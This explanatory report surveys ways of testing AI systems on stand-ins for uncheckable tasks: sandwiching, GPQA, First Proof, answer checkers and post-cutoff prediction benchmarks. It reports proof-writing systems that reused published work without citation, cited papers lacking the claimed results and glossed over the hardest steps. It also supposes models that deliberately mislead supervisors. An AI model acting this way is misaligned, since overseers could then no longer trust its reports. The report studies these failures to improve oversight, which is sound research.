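The agreement is useful because the two stand-ins have different weaknesses. Patch circuits cannot reveal errors in the gates they leave out, so Sedrakyan and colleagues divided the processor in five different ways for each number of patches. Mirror circuits can hide errors that cancel, so the researchers ran each one with 64 sets of random changes to its gates. They also started the mirror circuits from random strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones, give or take one. The processor misread a 1 as a 0 about 1.3% of the time but a 0 as a 1 only 0.2% of the time, so mirror circuits that always ended in zeros would have scored too well.

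However, Sedrakyan and colleagues compared the stand-ins only with each other. Google's argument had depended on comparing them with full circuits shallow enough to check. Sedrakyan and colleagues ran no such circuits, although their own estimates of the computation required imply that Frontier could calculate a million probabilities at 20 cycles in only a few minutes. They did test whether the cutting trick could imitate their result, and found that it reached at most about a tenth of the processor's score.

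For structured circuits, Montanez-Barrera and Michielsen (2026), in *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking*, replaced fidelity with a score that is easy to calculate at any size. On Helios, they ran an optimisation algorithm that splits a network into two groups and tries to maximise the total weight of the links between them. Anyone can add up the weights for a proposed split. For circuits of up to 48 qubits, they also ran simulations on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, and could not clearly distinguish Helios's results from error-free ones. Some of these comparisons used as few as ten runs, so they could have missed a modest loss of quality.

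Above 48 qubits, the only available comparison was with random guessing. The processor still found better splits than chance at 93 qubits, but not at 95. Beating chance is a much lower standard than matching an error-free processor. It shows that errors had not destroyed all the useful information, but not how much was left.

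## Exam questions that only experts can answer

Whether an answer is checkable depends on who is checking. A chemist can mark a question about organic synthesis that a historian can't. Sandwiching, which Bowkis and colleagues recommend for studying automated safety research, uses this difference by giving non-experts a task whose answers they can't check, just as nobody can check the answers to a target task. Cotra (2021) came up with the name in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, because the AI model sits between a group of people who are less capable than it at the task and a group who are more capable.

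In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program have to supervise a model that writes short programs. In another, people who speak only English or only French supervise a translation model. The supervisors might split the work among many people or train other models to explain technical terms. They succeed if the model does as well as it would under expert supervision. Cotra saw this as practice for a time when people have to supervise models more capable than nearly everyone in nearly every field.

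*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in more detail. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task reliably, and the experts mark the result only after that. The exercise therefore tests the whole team of non-experts and model, along with their method of working. Researchers can repeat it with new methods, but they are looking for one that works the first time, because no expert will be there to mark a target task.

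### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The participants lacked the knowledge these questions called for. The other task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories roughly 5,000 words long. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes.

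Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the model, then another 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and excludes one participant per task. In the votes, more confident answers had more weight.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
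| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while individual accuracy rose 18 points. The group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. On a target task, nobody could pick out the roughly 16 wrong answers that the group was almost certain about.

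The omitted participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Bowman and colleagues left them out because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, but they acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. They also showed participants the right answer after each question. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But because of it, participants never had to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to trust, which is a large part of the difficulty with a target.

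### Questions that a web search won't answer

MMLU and QuALITY were existing tests, but GPQA, a set of science questions published in 2023 by David Rein and colleagues, was written partly for experiments of this kind. People who had or were working towards a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and explained the answers. A second expert in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the new version. Then three skilled people from other fields, who were offered bonuses to encourage them to try hard, attempted it with full access to the web but without AI assistants.

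The outsiders spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65%, and GPT-4, then the leading model, got 39%. The human scores cover all the questions collected, of which 448 are in the main set. GPQA Diamond is a stricter selection of 198 questions. Most of the outsiders got each of these wrong, and either both checking experts got it right or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake.

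Models have since overtaken the experts. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. Vals AI's ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, has a top score of 95.45% and no longer adds new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the usual method of building such tests obsolete, because it relies on short, easily marked questions that experts answer better than AI. Test writers now use harder questions. For one newer set, OpenAI recruited 42 former science-olympiad medallists or coaches and 45 scientists, and selected the questions partly by testing them on its own models.

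The best current models therefore no longer score between outsiders and experts on GPQA. A tester can still use the questions with a weaker model, but then must assume that supervising a weak model is like supervising a strong one.

### Agreement as ground truth

A solution planted by a tester is correct by construction, whereas the ground truth in GPQA is the question writer's opinion, supported by the agreement of other experts. The checking experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions could be faulty. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the checking expert recognised their own mistake, and counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and sound ones that the checking expert got wrong, in unknown proportions.

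The Diamond selection removes most of the faulty questions but not all, because two experts guessing at random will both pick a wrong official answer one time in 16. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, had experts review the 198 Diamond questions and kept 191 as unambiguous and ready to use, which suggests that about 3.5% are faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions where the pattern of many models' answers casts doubt on the official answer, and flags 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it covers. On these, weak models answer almost at random, while strong ones tend to agree on another option. Only an expert could tell whether the official answer is wrong or the other option is plausible enough to mislead strong models.

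If seven of the 198 questions are faulty, a perfect solver would be guaranteed only about 96.5%, so the leading model's 96.3% is about as high as the test can measure.

Requiring more agreement among experts makes the answers more reliable, but it probably also makes the questions less like the uncheckable ones they stand in for. The Diamond selection presumably discards some questions that are sound but so hard that other specialists in the field get them wrong. Of all the questions collected, these may be the most like questions that nobody can answer, but a tester can't tell them apart from the faulty ones.

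### What supervisors can exploit

Exam questions have features that help a supervisor but that a target task may lack. Somebody already knows the answer, and experts have usually written about the subject, so a model may have learned the answer from them. The MMLU participants came to trust the model's facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning. This works when the answer depends on known facts, but not when it can only be reached through a long chain of reasoning. Bowman and colleagues note that their model had probably seen many similar multiple-choice questions on the web, and they expect supervision to matter most on tasks that are further from a model's training.

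The multiple-choice format also helps. Some participants asked the model about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that one answer could not influence the next. Participants working on the stories asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Neither method works if nobody has listed the possible answers and no text contains the right one.

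Experts also agree on the answers to good exam questions, but even after seeing the same evidence, they may disagree on a target such as how much laboratory experiments reveal about an AI system's later behaviour.

Defenders of sandwiching can reply that the questions don't need to be alike. Cotra and Bowman et al. both base the comparison on the supervisor's position of having to rely on a more knowledgeable model. On this view, only the gap in knowledge between supervisor and model has to match. A chemistry question can then stand in for a question that nobody can answer, provided that the supervisor is equally far behind the model on both. This explains why an ordinary reading test can also stand in once the tester adds a time limit.

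The reply is reasonable, but testers still can't measure the gap on the targets. The kind of gap seems to matter as well as its size. In the 2022 experiment, the model alone scored about the same on both tasks, but its help closed half the distance between the groups' votes and the experts on MMLU and more than four-fifths of it on QuALITY. The fraction may be higher on QuALITY because people could check quotations against the story. With only 100 questions per condition, both fractions are rough.

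A model that tries to mislead its supervisors would create another kind of gap. The chat assistant made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to deceive. Bowman and colleagues suggest a harder test in which two copies of a model debate a question in front of the non-experts, and one copy may have to argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can.

### From exam questions to unsolved ones

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic answer checkers on exam questions before turning to unsolved ones. They collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, starting from about three million unanswered ones. They kept questions that had attracted interest for at least two years without an answer, and that AI models and then human reviewers judged clear and difficult. They wanted a checker that would discard wrong answers before experts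 spent time on them. To choose one, they compared checkers on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very hard questions with known answers. They left out multiple-choice questions because the unsolved questions had no answer options.

The simplest checker asked a model whether an answer was correct. The more elaborate ones put each answer through three stages. A model first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question, then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged the whole answer. It did each step three times, and a single rejection discarded the answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. About 65 of the 500 answers were right.

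| Checker | Answers passed | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 445 | 59 (13%) |
| o3, simple question | 246 | 51 (21%) |
| o3, three stages | 71 | 22 (31%) |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must pass | 40 | 16 (40%) |

The simple question to Claude was useless because 13% of the answers were right before any checking. The strictest checker gave the correct verdict on 85.4% of answers, less than the 87% that rejecting every answer would have scored. The share of passed answers that are right is a more useful figure, and it never exceeded 40%.

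Nie and colleagues then used the three-stage o3 checker on eight models' answers to the unsolved questions. It passed at least one answer to 144 of them. By September 2025, people had reviewed 91 of these questions, including some reviewers who had originally asked them. They found right answers to 10, or 11%, compared with 31% on the exam. It is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so wrong answers are probably overrepresented among the reviewed cases. But for the share across all 144 questions to reach 31%, about 35 of the remaining 53 would need to have right answers, which seems unlikely.

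The share of passed answers that are right can be much lower on the unsolved questions just because right answers are rarer there, even if the checker is equally good at judging both sets. On the exam, it passed 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. Suppose it did the same on the unsolved questions, but only 4% of the answers there were right. Then out of 1,000 answers, it would pass about 14 of the 40 right ones and 109 of the 960 wrong ones, and 11% of the passed answers would be right.

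The checker was stricter on the unsolved questions, though. It passed 14% of all answers on the exam, but only 5% of the answers to unsolved questions from the four models that took part in both tests. If it had still passed 11% of wrong answers, as it did on the exam, it would have passed at least 11% of the answers to the unsolved questions. Nobody systematically reviewed the answers it rejected, so we don't know how many were right.

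It also had no way to look up references, and many of the wrong answers it passed cited ones that don't exist. The exam may have hidden this weakness, which presumably matters less when answers can be compared with a short official one.

Nie and colleagues used only one checker on the full set of unsolved questions, so we don't know whether it was the best choice. They had tried several on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, and the results resembled those on the exam. But that sample is small, and people had already been able to answer those questions. On the exam, the ranking of the answering models varied widely between checkers, and four of the five models came first under at least one checker. Nie and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by a checker's verdicts alone.

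### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. If the wrong answers in a test are clumsily written, a judge who dislikes clumsy writing will score well and then miss a mistake in a well-written answer to a target task. Recchia and colleagues argue that a judging method is harder to trust on new problems without knowing whether its judges find the actual errors.

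In one test, AI models judged solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, for which experts had written a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one. The judge had to say whether a given solution was correct and, if not, identify the first error. The best F1 score for verdicts was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and approving every solution would give 0.67. The best model at finding errors identified the expert's error in 69% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o was worse at finding the error than Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but its verdicts were about as good, so recording only verdicts would have hidden the difference.

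Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, it still matched the expert's description only 78.5% of the time. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds some error.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a computer program worked but gave a faulty reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of them. Human experts matched the reference explanation in only 26%, so experts often disagreed about what the fault was. On a broader set of arguments about programs, experts scored 0.89 for their verdicts but matched the reference explanation only 60% of the time. Testers can more confidently expect a judge's skill to carry over if they mark its reasons, but the ground truth for reasons is less reliable than for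 verdicts.

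## Research problems solved but not yet published

Experts wrote the GPQA questions for an exam, so the questions may differ from those that come up in research. A mathematician who solves a research problem often takes months to publish the solution. Until then, the problem can stand in for problems that nobody has solved, because the mathematician knows the answer and no AI model should have read it. First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, has tested AI systems on three batches of ten such problems.

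### From an open trial to a controlled one

Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) published the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February. Each question came from the research of one of the eleven, who had already proved the answer in roughly five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted, which committed them to those answers without revealing them, and released the readable versions about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

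Nobody enforced rules or graded the results for the first batch. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI. The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves, in May and June 2026, and had experts referee every solution.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems on ten problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times to write and check a solution. ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.

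Thirty experts then graded the solutions, and the organisers hid which system had written each one. Two or three experts rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A solution with an error could still pass if the referee would trust another expert to fix the error and would not need to check the fix. A correct solution could not fail for bad writing or missing citations. The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution.

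| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

There were 39 solutions instead of 40 because OpenAI's service failed while ProofCouncil was working on one problem. Momus also had technical faults. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this count combines the successes of four systems. A single system's own score is a better guide to how far to trust it, though ten problems give only a rough estimate. Five passes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

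### Real problems without a public trace

Many mathematics tests use problems with a number or formula as the answer, so that a program can mark them. First Proof asks for proofs, because that is what mathematicians usually need. The organisers invited the contributors, most of them in the United States, and the contributors chose which of their problems to offer. The ten questions in the first batch are therefore not a random sample of current research questions, although Abouzaid and colleagues described them as "sampled from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on".

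The answers had never appeared online, in talks or anywhere else in public. The mathematicians had tried the first batch of questions on ordinary AI services, where Google kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they used only services that promised not to keep any conversations. These precautions prevent a system from looking up the exact answer, but it could still find a published proof of something very similar.

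The organisers also balanced the second batch across fields, from computability theory to stochastic differential equations. A system may be much better in one field than another, so ten problems from a single field could be a poor guide to its performance in the others. However, one problem per field is too few to measure a system's success rate in that field, so a tester whose target problems come mostly from geometry can't reweight the results to match, as they could with short and long questions.

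### Difficulty estimates registered in advance

Before testing, the contributors to the second batch wrote down how novel and hard their problems were. Most also estimated how long the problem had taken them or would take somebody else. Without a record like this, a contributor who sees an AI system solve a problem may decide that it was easy all along.

| Field | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
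|---|---|---|
| Computability | Several days | 3 |
| Discrete geometry | Quick if you know a related proof, otherwise perhaps years | 3 |
| Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 |
| Stochastic equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 |
| Lattices | 4–5 months | 2 |
| Topology | A few hours | 4 |
| Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
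| Algebraic combinatorics | Fairly short once you know the trick | 3 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

These estimates are rough, and the one for the lattice problem covers work on a larger conjecture. They were also a poor guide to which problems the AI systems could solve. Two systems gave essentially flawless solutions to the lattice problem, which came out of months of serious work by two mathematicians. None made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had probably taken its contributor the equivalent of a few full days. The estimates help to show that the problems are about as hard for people as real research is, but they are weak evidence that the same is true for AI systems.

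The estimates depend on what the solver has read, even for people. One referee thought an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve the computability problem in a few hours.

### Short proofs and settled questions

The organisers limited the human proofs to about five pages in the first batch and eight in the second. Abouzaid and colleagues attributed the first limit to the technical limitations of AI systems at the time. Most of the questions in that batch were lemmas, small steps in larger works whose main results they thought the systems could not prove. A high score on such problems is therefore weak evidence that a system can produce longer proofs.

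A solver who is given a lemma from a larger work also doesn't have to work out which statement to prove. The mathematicians had already put significant effort into identifying the lemma as a crucial step, whereas someone with an unsolved problem has to find the useful lemmas first. The organisers acknowledge that proving well-posed statements is only part of research. They consider coming up with conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important, but have no concrete proposals for testing it.

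A problem that has been solved is also known to be solvable. Four of the ten problems in the second batch stated the result to be proved, so the solver didn't have to find out whether it was true. When the wording left this open, Momus twice tried to prove a false statement. Nobody can rule out that mistake in advance for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows yet whether the statement is true.

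This probably makes the solved problems easier than many of the open problems they stand in for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved 7 of 10 problems in First Proof's third batch, while a pre-release version of the model solved 2 of the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Erdős problems were chosen partly for their difficulty and required computer-checkable proofs, so the gap isn't only because they were unsolved.

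*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes tests of that harness on 30 open problems, collected mainly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. In 21 reviews, no mathematician reported that a claimed solution was false. This is encouraging evidence that the harness is reliable when it claims success, but it doesn't show how often the harness succeeds.

### Screening against current models

Testers often try candidate problems on current models and discard those that the models solve. This leaves more room to measure future progress, but it changes what the score means.

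Suppose a model solves each problem half the time. A tester runs it once on each of 100 problems and keeps the 50 or so it fails. The model's first-attempt score on those problems is 0% because the tester selected them for failure, but it would solve about half of them on a second attempt.

A fresh attempt removes all of the bias only if the model finds all the problems equally hard. Suppose it solves 50 of them 90% of the time and the other 50 only 10%. The average is still 50%. On the first trial, it should solve 45 of the easier problems and 5 of the harder ones, so the tester keeps 5 easier and 45 harder ones. On a fresh attempt, it should solve 9 of these 50, or 18%. If the tester also reran the discarded problems, the model should solve 41 of those, and the two groups together would give the right average.

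Screening can also distort comparisons between models. If a second model also solves half of the 100 problems, but its successes are unrelated to the first model's, it should still solve about half of the kept problems. It would then appear almost three times as good as the first model, although the two are equally good on the full set.

In the first batch, the mathematicians tried about 20 questions on the models to learn roughly what they could solve. They excluded a question if a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about, but their published criteria did not exclude questions just because a model could solve them. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the models confidently wrote proofs for all ten of the final questions, and two of the proofs were correct.

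The second batch had stricter screening. Contributors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems and that the organisers wanted to know whether any were "broken", meaning that a leading model could already solve them. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. About a month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not used in the screening, solved five of them. It was a stronger model and had more time, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from having another attempt.

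Abouzaid and colleagues report that two problems were dropped at this stage because a model had immediately reduced one to a published result and found a paper from which the answer to the other quickly followed. If both had stayed and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved them, its score would have been 7 out of 12 instead of 5 out of 10. That change is small compared with the uncertainty from having only ten problems. Momus was at a slight disadvantage because its base model was one of those used for screening.

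The two discarded problems also show a conflict between testing a model's ability to prove things and matching real research. Discarding them prevents a successful literature search from counting as a proof. But in real research, some questions that mathematicians believe to be open already follow from an existing paper, and a model that finds the paper has answered the question.

### What the referees saw

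The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz contributed the discrete geometry problem, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved after about four years of occasional work. He had worded it so that nobody could simply apply the published theorem, but three systems solved it by adapting the published proof. Two of them reused the proof's labels without citing it, which the editors said would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

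A Chinese news report, 王's *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (2026), quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, as saying that the problems the systems failed were not necessarily harder, but were further from the published literature. This affects how well newly solved problems match unsolved ones. Mathematicians read that literature too, so problems that remain unsolved for years are probably further from any published proof, on average, than problems somebody has just solved.

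The systems could also find new arguments. ProofCouncil's solution to the stochastic equations problem used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

In many of the other solutions, the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. Some asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. For the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was nearly the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. For the stochastic equations problem, it used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble noticing.

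Referees may also miss the subtler mistakes of a better system. The held-out proofs reduce this risk by showing which answer is right and where the main difficulty lies. They help less when a system takes a new approach, and some are incomplete. The probability problem asked for which values of *p* a certain inequality holds, but its contributors could prove the inequality only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which the referees had to judge on its own merits.

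### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of the third batch on 14 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and the 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They could give negative scores, so a wrong answer was worse than none. This scoring is closer to how people would use a system on unsolved problems, where a wrong proof can waste days of an expert's time. The table counts a problem as passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. The base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

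| System | Main base model | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but passed fewer problems than the model alone, so a score reflects the whole system, not just its base model. Siege submitted nothing for some problems, which lowered its number of passes but protected it from negative scores.

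The rise from five passes for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to seven for GPT-6 Astra may not reflect progress. Each batch had only ten problems, so luck could explain the difference. The problems and the scoring had also changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two batches into one success rate. The organisers would have to run an old system on the new problems to tell whether the systems had improved or the problems had become easier.

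Running new systems on the old problems is less reliable, because First Proof publishes the solutions along with the results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that Ansatz, a newer UCLA system, passed all ten problems of the second batch. But an AI model marked the solutions, one of the passes was for a partial result, and some searches continued beyond the first run. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these passes from expert validation.

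## Findings published after a model's training data ends

First Proof depends on mathematicians who will keep a finished proof to themselves for months. As Bowkis and colleagues suggest, a tester can get held-out answers more easily by using findings published after a model's knowledge cutoff. Anyone can look these findings up, so the tester has to keep the model off the live web. The tester also has to get the publication dates and the model's cutoff date right.

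### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by changing "decreases" to "increases". The solver had to pick the real one. For models, Luo and colleagues measured how probable each version was under the model, word by word, and counted the more probable version as the model's choice.

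The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 human experts 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Answers from the people who rated their own expertise highest on a given question were right 66.2% of the time. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods too, and not just rejecting the altered abstract because tampering had made it more surprising.

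How hard a question was for people barely predicted how hard it was for models. The rank correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models' lead over people was smaller on 100 further cases in which GPT-4 wrote the false versions. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that even models trained on reversed text excelled at BrainBench, so the models' skill probably has little to do with how people read abstracts.

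Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *SciPredict*. They recruited experts to write 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using papers first posted online after 31 March 2025. The solver reads a description of the experiment and its measurements, then predicts the result. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice. Another 32% require a written answer, which a language model marks against the experts' list of points. The remaining 28% require a number, and any answer within an accepted range is correct. For example, in a question about rats with damaged tendons, the solver has to predict how much two treatments will differ on a tissue score after eight weeks, and any answer from 4 to 6 points is correct.

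The experts had to choose these ranges, and some are much wider than others. For one question about a light-sensitive electrode, any time from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds counts as correct, a twentyfold spread.

Without web search, 15 leading models from early 2026 scored between 14% and 26%. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of them with doctorates, scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 10 to 13% overall, so the weakest models barely beat chance. Newer models may do better.

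The drop from 81% on BrainBench to about 20% on SciPredict may be due as much to the form of the questions as to the science. Models scored highest on SciPredict's multiple-choice questions, and their scores fell when Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the same questions. Someone planning an experiment has no such options, so the scores on written and numerical answers are a better guide to how well a model would predict their results.

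The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings, but the models' own ratings were nearly useless for predicting it. A tester could therefore have experts rate the target questions on the same scale and reweight the scores, as with short and long questions.

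### Mathematics problems that were open until 2026

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 200 research questions in mathematics. People solved 110 of them in 2026, often with the help of AI, and the other 90 were still open when the three checked. They confirmed 85 of the answers by computer, most by running a complete proof through Lean, a program that checks every step, and the rest by recomputing a finite object such as a counterexample.

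Seven AI agents then attempted 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones. An agent had three hours per problem and had to submit a proof in Lean, so it got no credit for guessing "true" or "false". It had either no search, a search limited to material from before 6 January 2026, or the live web. The earliest solution appeared about a week after that date.

Several agents gave up within minutes, so Yao and colleagues ran the test again with a program that told an agent to continue whenever it stopped early. The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each agent solved in these longer runs. The middle column covers only the problems that a model was unlikely to have seen in training.

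| Model | No search | No search, unexposed problems only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

The live-web scores mostly measure how well an agent can look things up. In 167 of the 181 successes with the live web, the agent had first fetched a page with the published solution. One problem, about sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, had a Lean proof that had been public since April. No agent solved it in 28 attempts without the live web. With live web access, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's web page or a forum thread that linked to the proof. The search limited to older material made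 no consistent difference, which suggests that it kept the solutions out.

### Are solved problems like unsolved ones?

Solved problems may not be as hard as open ones, because people tend to solve easier problems first.

Suppose a list has 100 open problems on 1 January, 50 easier and 50 harder. During the year, mathematicians solve 60% of the easier problems and 10% of the harder ones. The solved set then has 30 easier problems and 5 harder ones, while 20 easier and 45 harder ones stay open. A model that can solve 40% of the easier kind and 4% of the harder kind would get about 35% of the solved set right, but only about 15% of the open set. A tester who used the model's score on the solved set to estimate its score on the open set would overestimate it by more than a factor of two, even though nobody chose the problems unfairly.

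The bias arises only if the same problems are easy for the model and the mathematicians. How hard a problem is for people is often a poor predictor of how hard it is for models, which would weaken the bias. But according to the published solutions, an AI system supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems, and different models tend to have difficulty with the same problems. The solved problems will therefore probably be easier for a new model than the open ones, many of which earlier systems have presumably tried and failed to solve.

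Yao and colleagues scored every problem for importance, and the two sets scored similarly, with 4.15 out of 5 for the solved problems and 4.37 for the open ones. But importance differs from difficulty, and they say the scores do not predict whether a model will succeed. The sets also came from different sources, as a public collection of formally stated conjectures and Wikipedia's lists together supplied 50 of the 90 open problems but only 13 of the 110 solved ones.

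Four problems that Yao and colleagues first listed as open moved to the solved set during the work, including whether 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational. This supports the match between the two sets, because a tester would have counted these problems as targets a month or two earlier.

The agents' results can't settle whether the solved and open problems are equally hard. Without the live web, the agents solved eight different problems, all from the solved set. If the two sets were equally hard, all eight would be among the 40 solved problems by chance about 14% of the time. Three of the eight were of lower importance than Yao and colleagues normally allowed, and mathematicians had solved them with short constructions. The score on the solved set depends heavily on including these three, which account for 44 of the 53 successes. Without them, the probability of a chance result rises from 14%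 to 28%, and the agents' success rate on the solved set falls from 4.7% to 0.9%.

A tester with more data could sort the solved problems by solution date. If a model scores steadily lower on problems solved later, it will probably score lower still on unsolved ones.

### Findings that were public before the paper

A finding can become public long before the paper's official date. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built 25 tasks for *BioStudyBench* from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance, including on preprint servers, and dropped 95 candidates because of earlier preprints. Some database records with missing information carried a default date of 1 January, so their search tools checked every date again.

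Luo and colleagues couldn't be sure that BrainBench's abstracts had no earlier versions, so they checked whether models had memorised them. They compared how well a model predicted a passage with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If the model predicts a passage well but the program can't shrink it much, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and BrainBench did not. However, the measure failed to separate papers known to be in some models' training data from papers known to be absent, so it may miss a paper that appeared only once in the training data. The other checks are more convincing. Models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch without the test papers also beat the human experts.

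Clinical trials pose a similar problem, because companies announce them before they start. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) describes a test in which models rank possible drug targets for a disease. As a check, the paper leaves out the first year after each model's cutoff, when trials announced earlier are most likely to turn up. The scores still showed no significant drop after the cutoff.

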